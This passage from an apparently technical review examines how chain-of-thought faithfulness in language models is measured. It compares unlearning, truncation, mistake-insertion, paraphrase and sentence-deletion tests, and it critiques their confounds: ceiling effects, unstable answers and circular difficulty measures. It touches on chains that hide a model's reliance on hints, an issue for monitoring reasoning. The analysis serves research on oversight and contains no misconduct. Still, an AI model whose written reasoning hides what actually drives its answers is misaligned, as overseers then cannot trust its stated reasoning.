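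The two percentages come from different sets of chains, because unlearning excludes every question on which the chain changed the answer. The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable, with 36 per cent precision and 31 per cent recall, but the findings held on a stricter subset of chains that contained none of the hint's wording.

In 2026, Sun and colleagues trained models to do well on one test and checked whether their scores on the others improved. Using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, they sampled several chains for each question in OpenBookQA and LogiQA and used one test to choose the most and least faithful. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it over the worst.

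Training on a text-editing test raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens produced about 83 per cent of the gain from training on unlearning directly, but training on inserted mistakes produced only about a fifth. Training on unlearning also raised the contextual scores in 47 of 55 cases. The gains were small. Even the best transfer raised the unlearning score by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

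The text-editing tests were less consistent with one another. Training on one test raised the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, but training on the mistake-insertion test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12. Sun and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing score fell because that test is scored in the opposite direction.

This lack of agreement is more striking because the truncation, mistake and filler scores all start from the same quantity, the probability of the answer after the intact chain. Anything that makes a model more confident in that answer tends to raise all three scores. Training also improved accuracy on OpenBookQA by 6 to 8 per cent on average, so some of the shared gains may reflect greater confidence rather than a closer link between chain and answer.

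Disagreement between the two families doesn't prove that either is wrong. If unlearning has an effect and deleting the text doesn't, the content of the step may already have been stored in the model's weights. If deleting the text has an effect and unlearning doesn't, the chain may have supplied something the model computed while writing, such as the arrangement of boxes after the ninth swap, which isn't stored in the weights. Either result could also come from a faulty edit. But when the families disagree, a score from one of them can't be treated as the faithfulness of the chain.

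Agreement between the tests doesn't prove that they are valid either. If a model is unsure of its answer, almost any disturbance to the text or the weights may change that answer, and both tests would then classify the chain as faithful. Sun and colleagues say that they measure how far the tests agree and don't verify that they are valid. The benchmark with known verdicts could help settle the matter, but Zaman and Srivastava didn't run the unlearning test on it.

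## When can scores be compared across difficulty levels and model sizes?

The benchmark with known verdicts compares two explanations of one answer, so it can't show whether an AOC of 0.02 on an easy task means less reliance than 0.44 on a hard one. To compare these scores, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the same answers as the score. They use several measures of difficulty, which often give conflicting results.

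### What makes a question hard for a model?

*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) defines difficulty as the number of steps in the reasoning. By this measure, adding 2 and 3 is easy, and solving an equation by substitution and factorisation is hard. Steps are easy to count, but models often write more than they need. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about images and diagrams. The models normally wrote long chains of reasoning, but they could often answer correctly without any.

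Other researchers use human labels, such as school grade or expert ratings. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared step counts and human labels with the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six question sets. They used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty *b* and each test-taker, here a language model, an ability *θ*:

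P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability. At a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 27 per cent chance, and one with an ability of 3 has an 88 per cent chance.

The number of steps correlated with this difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Most human labels were also poor predictors. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between Rasch difficulty and human ratings of mathematics problems. Results on questions that are hard for people may therefore not hold for questions that are hard for models.

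Researchers still use the Rasch model, for example in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), but it gives each question a single difficulty, *b*, for all models. A question's difficulty for a particular model corresponds to the gap between that model's ability, *θ*, and *b*. The estimates also depend on whether the models wrote out reasoning before answering, since a question can be hard without a chain of thought and easy with one. Direct accuracy, which is accuracy without a chain of thought, is the most relevant measure for a truncation test, but it comes from the same answers that the test uses.

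### Measuring difficulty and reliance with the same answers

Caldarella and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the length of the shortest truncated chain from which the model answers correctly. This suits their purpose of measuring how often models keep reasoning after they have reached the right answer. But using this definition to test whether truncation scores rise with difficulty would be circular. In a four-step chain where the model's answer stays right once it is right, the difficulty alone determines the AOC, which is 0 if the model needs no steps and 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875 if it needs one, two, three or four.

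The circularity is harder to see in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026). The study gave six models 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. It then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. For example, GPT-4o-mini cited heart abnormalities in a question about a newborn, and changed its answer when the question no longer mentioned them. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer. This test edits the question instead of the chain, but its score also depends on whether the answer changes.

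Bolla and colleagues classed 102 questions as easy, 25 as medium and 23 as hard, based on how often the same six models got them right. Faithfulness correlated at 0.41 with difficulty and at −0.47 with how consistent a model's answers were over ten attempts. In a caption, they write that harder questions elicit "more causally grounded reasoning", but in the text they call the result exploratory because there were so few hard questions.

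Unstable answers could produce the same trend, as they could in the paraphrase test, because models tend to answer hard questions less consistently. Suppose removing a concept never has any effect. If a model splits its answers 95 to 5 between two options on an easy question, two attempts will differ 9.5 per cent of the time. If it splits them 60 to 40 on a hard question, two attempts will differ 48 per cent of the time, and the model would look about five times as faithful on the hard question.

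We can check this against the paper's figures. If a model's most common answer makes up 92 per cent of its attempts, two attempts must give different answers at least 8 per cent of the time. Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times, keeping all the clinical details, and measured how often the answer stayed the same.

| Model | Changes between two attempts (minimum) | Changes after rewording | Changes after removing a cited concept |
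|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited, so unstable answers could account for their entire faithfulness scores. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removing a concept had more than twice the effect of rewording, which is better evidence that the cited concepts mattered. The comparison is rough because some rewordings may have altered the clinical details.

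Bolla and colleagues could have graded difficulty with a separate group of models. That would stop one model's unlucky answers from raising both its score and the difficulty rating, but questions that are hard for other models would probably still produce unstable answers. The group would also have to be large and varied. When *RIDE* used only 11 models from the Qwen family, its difficulty estimates correlated poorly with both accuracy and human ratings.

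### How much of the spread comes from the ceiling?

As shown earlier, the share of answers that change when the chain is removed can't exceed the smaller of 1 and 2 − *a* − *b*, where *a* is accuracy without a chain and *b* is accuracy with one. Dividing the truncation scores on the eight question sets by this limit gives an idea of how much of their spread the limit could explain. Lanham and colleagues didn't do this, so the last two columns are new calculations from their published figures.

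| Task | AOC, truncation | Limit | AOC divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The division reduces the ratio of the highest score to the lowest from 22 to about three, and it moves ARC Easy from last place to third. Most of the difference between ARC Easy and AQuA could therefore come from the ceiling, though AQuA still has the highest score by a wide margin.

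The ranking of the easy tasks is unreliable because the published figures are rounded. A published AOC of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the ratio for ARC Easy lies between about 0.18 and 0.32, and the ratio for ARC Challenge lies between 0.20 and 0.26. Rounding hardly affects the ratios for AQuA and LogiQA.

Nobody has validated this ratio as a measure of reliance, and there are good reasons not to use it. An AOC can exceed the limit, and the division doesn't correct for guessing, which alone could explain the score on LogiQA. On ARC Easy, the ratio concerns at most 8 questions in 100. The model got the other 92 right with and without its chain, and dividing by 0.08 doesn't show whether it used the chain on any of them.

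The same division would be wrong for inserted mistakes. A mistake can lower accuracy below what the model achieves with no chain, so the limit for truncation doesn't apply. The correct limit depends on accuracy after the mistake, which Lanham and colleagues don't report. Using the truncation limit anyway would give ARC Easy 0.07 / 0.08, or 0.88, compared with 0.52 for AQuA, and so make the easiest task look the most reliant on the chain.

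### What each remedy fixes and breaks

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy with and without a chain beside every score. A truncation test already includes the answers needed for both. Readers can then work out the limit and look for tasks with similar accuracies. For example, MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the same AOC, also have similar accuracies both with and without a chain, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing AQuA with ARC Easy. But reporting accuracy doesn't correct a score, and most pairs of tasks won't match this well.

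Subtracting a resampling rate corrects for unstable answers if researchers resample the right thing. Three hypothetical models illustrate why. Each answers four-option questions and changes 75 per cent of its answers when the chain is removed.

| Model | Answers again after the same chain | Writes a new chain and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its chain and always guesses | 75% change | 75% change |
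| Guesses while writing the chain, then follows it | 0% change | 75% change |
| Finds the right answer by writing the chain, and guesses without one | 0% change | 0% change |

If we subtract the changes found after the same chain, the three models score 0, 75 and 75. These scores are correct because only the first model ignores its chain. If we instead subtract the changes found with a new chain, the second model also scores 0, although its answer depends completely on what it wrote. For inserted mistakes, the corresponding baseline is to continue from the unedited text, cut off at the same point. As with paraphrasing, neither baseline removes the ceiling effect, and both need random sampling.

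Keeping only the questions that a model fails without a chain would avoid the ceiling, but the change rate at zero steps would then mostly reflect accuracy. The answer changes on every question the chain solves, so if the chain solves 70 of 100, at least 70 answers change. Later points on the curve can still show when the answer changes. The filter also discards most of an easy task, leaving about 4 questions in 100 on ARC Easy.

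A model that fails a question once may still be able to answer it. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Llama model solved 59 per cent of the problems in one such group when it tried again, and it failed both of two new attempts on only 47 of 185. Researchers who use this filter should therefore select questions with one set of attempts and score them with another.

The most promising way to compare models of different sizes is to match them on capability. In Xin's box problems, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B were about equally accurate on the steps before the edit, and they followed the edits equally often. When Xin compressed Qwen3 4B by storing its weights with less precision, its accuracy on the earlier steps fell from 96 to 88 per cent and the share of edits it followed fell from 91 to 87 per cent, although the number of parameters stayed the same. Both results suggest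 that capability matters more than size.

Models matched on one measure can still differ on another. For example, Qwen3 1.7B did clearly better than Gemma 3 4B on the problems with 24 swaps. For a truncation test, models need similar accuracy both with and without a chain of thought. Matching also excludes many of the comparisons people care about most, because usually no small model performs as well as a much larger one.

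To compare difficulty levels, researchers can use progressively harder problems in a single format, such as sums with more numbers or lists with more swaps, so that the subject and answer format stay constant. Answer format may matter a great deal. In Caldarella and colleagues' study, models reached a correct answer and then lost it on 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 24 per cent of free-form ones, though the questions also differed in other ways.

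Harder problems usually also have longer chains, which affects the score. With the trapezoidal rule, a model that finds its answer only at the last step has an AOC of 0.75 on a two-step chain and 0.98 on a 24-step chain, so scores need to be compared at the same chain length. Difficulty levels may also differ less than they seem to in how much the model needs the chain. Xin's capable models scored at chance without a chain on problems with four or more swaps. Longer problems were harder to work through in writing, but the models needed the chain just as much at 4 swaps as at 24.

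### Normalised loss of confidence

Recording probabilities instead of answers makes small effects visible on easy tasks, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 doesn't obviously mean the same as a fall from 0.51 to 0.50. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to put different models and tasks on one scale. They start from logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token, and their measure is the share of that margin that disappears when they corrupt the chain:

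NLDD = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

NLDD stands for normalised logit difference decay. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. It is negative if the model becomes more confident after the corruption, and above 100 if another answer overtakes the correct one.

Ye and colleagues first divide every margin by *S*, a constant that reflects how widely a model's logits vary, and say that this makes different models comparable. But *S* is the same before and after the corruption, so it cancels out, and only the division by the original margin affects NLDD. If *S* is 2, the margins in the example become 2 and 0.5, and NLDD is still 75.

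Three models were tested on 100 examples from each of GSM8K, the logic set PrOntoQA, and Dyck-n, which asks for the next closing bracket in a sequence. The table shows accuracy with the intact chain, followed by NLDD.

| Model | Dyck-n | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, 3.0 | 100%, 20.6 | 100%, 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 47%, 9.5 | 100%, 84.3 | 100%, 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0%, 12.5 | 99%, −52.5 | 100%, 61.5 |

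On PrOntoQA, all three models got nearly every question right with a chain, but their scores on this measure ranged from −52.5 to 84.3. This is an advantage over counting changed answers, where such high accuracy would force the scores close together.

The comparison between tasks is much weaker. Ye and colleagues corrupted one step and removed all the steps after it, so the score combines the effects of a mistake and a truncation. On GSM8K, the last steps usually contain the answer, so removing them could by itself reduce the margin to about zero, which gives an NLDD near 100. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score is also ambiguous, because the model may not have relied on the corrupted step or the earlier steps may already have been enough.

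We also can't tell how difficult the tasks were for these models. The models could generate only 10 to 30 tokens, so they were probably reading finished chains instead of writing their own. If so, an accuracy of 100 per cent is little evidence of how difficult a task was. Ye and colleagues don't report direct accuracy. They say they scored only examples with correct answers, yet they report a Dyck-n score for Gemma at 0 per cent accuracy. Their appendix gives lower Dyck-n scores for the other two models, 0.6 for Llama and 8.0 for DeepSeek-Coder. We therefore can't learn much from the bracket results about reliance on the chain in a hard task.

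### Testing closed models from the outside

Ye and colleagues' method needs logits, and testing a model's reasoning in place also requires editing what it has written and making it continue from there. Researchers can do both with an open model, but with a closed model they depend on what the provider's interface allows. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, avoided this problem by editing only the visible text. They had 16 open and closed models write step-by-step answers, deleted one sentence at a time, and sent the rest back in a new prompt with the question.

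Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that led the model to its original answer when it saw only that sentence and the question. The overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). The table shows five models on GSM8K and on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
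|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The scores do not establish Basu and Chakraborty's conclusions that most models' reasoning is decorative and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes it genuine. A model that can classify a review directly will give the same answer whichever sentence accompanies it, so its sufficiency will be close to 100 per cent and its overall score close to zero. GPT-5.4's score on reviews is what we would expect if the reviews were easy for it. The remaining sentences may also state the answer, which the model can copy.

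They argue that low necessity can't be due to redundant reasoning, because a necessity of 0.1 per cent would imply at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. This reverses their inequality, which sets a maximum on the number of routes, not a minimum. Two routes are enough, because if a model can reach the answer either from the chain or directly from the review, deleting a sentence from the chain may never change its answer.

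The high scores are even more doubtful. Reviews have only two possible labels, so a model that guessed at random would repeat its original answer about half the time. o4-mini did so in only 1.6 per cent of the sufficiency tests. It seems more likely that the software couldn't read most of the model's answers than that one sentence of reasoning reversed nearly all of them. If unreadable answers counted as changes, they would also explain its necessity score of 88 per cent.

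Basu and Chakraborty found an error of this kind in their own software. On a set of news articles, it at first picked up the category "world" wherever the word appeared. After they corrected this, Claude Opus's accuracy rose from 27 to 86 per cent and its necessity fell from 73 to 3.5 per cent. Kimi-K2.5's direct accuracy on the reviews, between 0 and 3 per cent, is suspicious for the same reason. The researchers got 0 per cent again with stricter prompts and concluded that the model can't classify a review without reasoning, but random guessing would be expected to score 50 per cent.

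Their most useful comparison keeps the model and the kind of question the same. They wrote short reviews with either one clue or several conflicting ones, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". With conflicting clues, necessity rose from 8 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3 to 35 for Claude Opus and from 18 to 30 for GPT-OSS-120B. This could be because models rely more on their written steps when the answer isn't obvious. A simpler explanation is that uncertain answers change more easily, which the researchers can't rule out because they didn't measure how often the answers changed without a deletion.

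Even with reliable software, this method would test how a model uses reasoning that it receives in a prompt. A model may also reason in a hidden section before it writes any visible steps, and again before it answers the new prompt. Aravindan and Kejriwal's results for closed models have a similar limit, since those models received a partial solution to finish. Jia and Mu continued the models' own chains, but tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for models with 70 billion or more. Researchers therefore often have the least direct evidence about the largest models.

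### Which comparisons are sound?

Two scores are easiest to compare when only one thing differs between them. If a small model scores 0.44 on algebra and a large one scores 0.02 on grade-school science, the difference could come from the task, the model or both. Testing both models on both tasks would help separate the two effects, but only if the models' accuracy ranges overlap.

When accuracies can't be matched, researchers can still report the scores, but shouldn't attribute the difference solely to reliance on the chain of thought. The conditions below apply to all three tests. A paraphrase test also needs evidence that the rewording preserved the meaning equally well in both cases.

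| Comparison | Conditions | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two tasks | Same answer format and number of options; similar accuracy with and without a chain; similar chain length; same kind of edit; a resampling baseline for each task | The subject, or edits that do more damage on one task |
| Two model sizes, one task | Same questions, decoding method and edits; no strong preference for particular answer letters; similar accuracy with and without a chain; for inserted mistakes, similar accuracy on the steps after the edit | Differences in training, unless the models come from one family and had the same training |
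| Different models and different tasks | Every model tested on every task; some overlap in accuracy; all the conditions above for each pair compared | The task, the model or their combination, if any of these results are missing |
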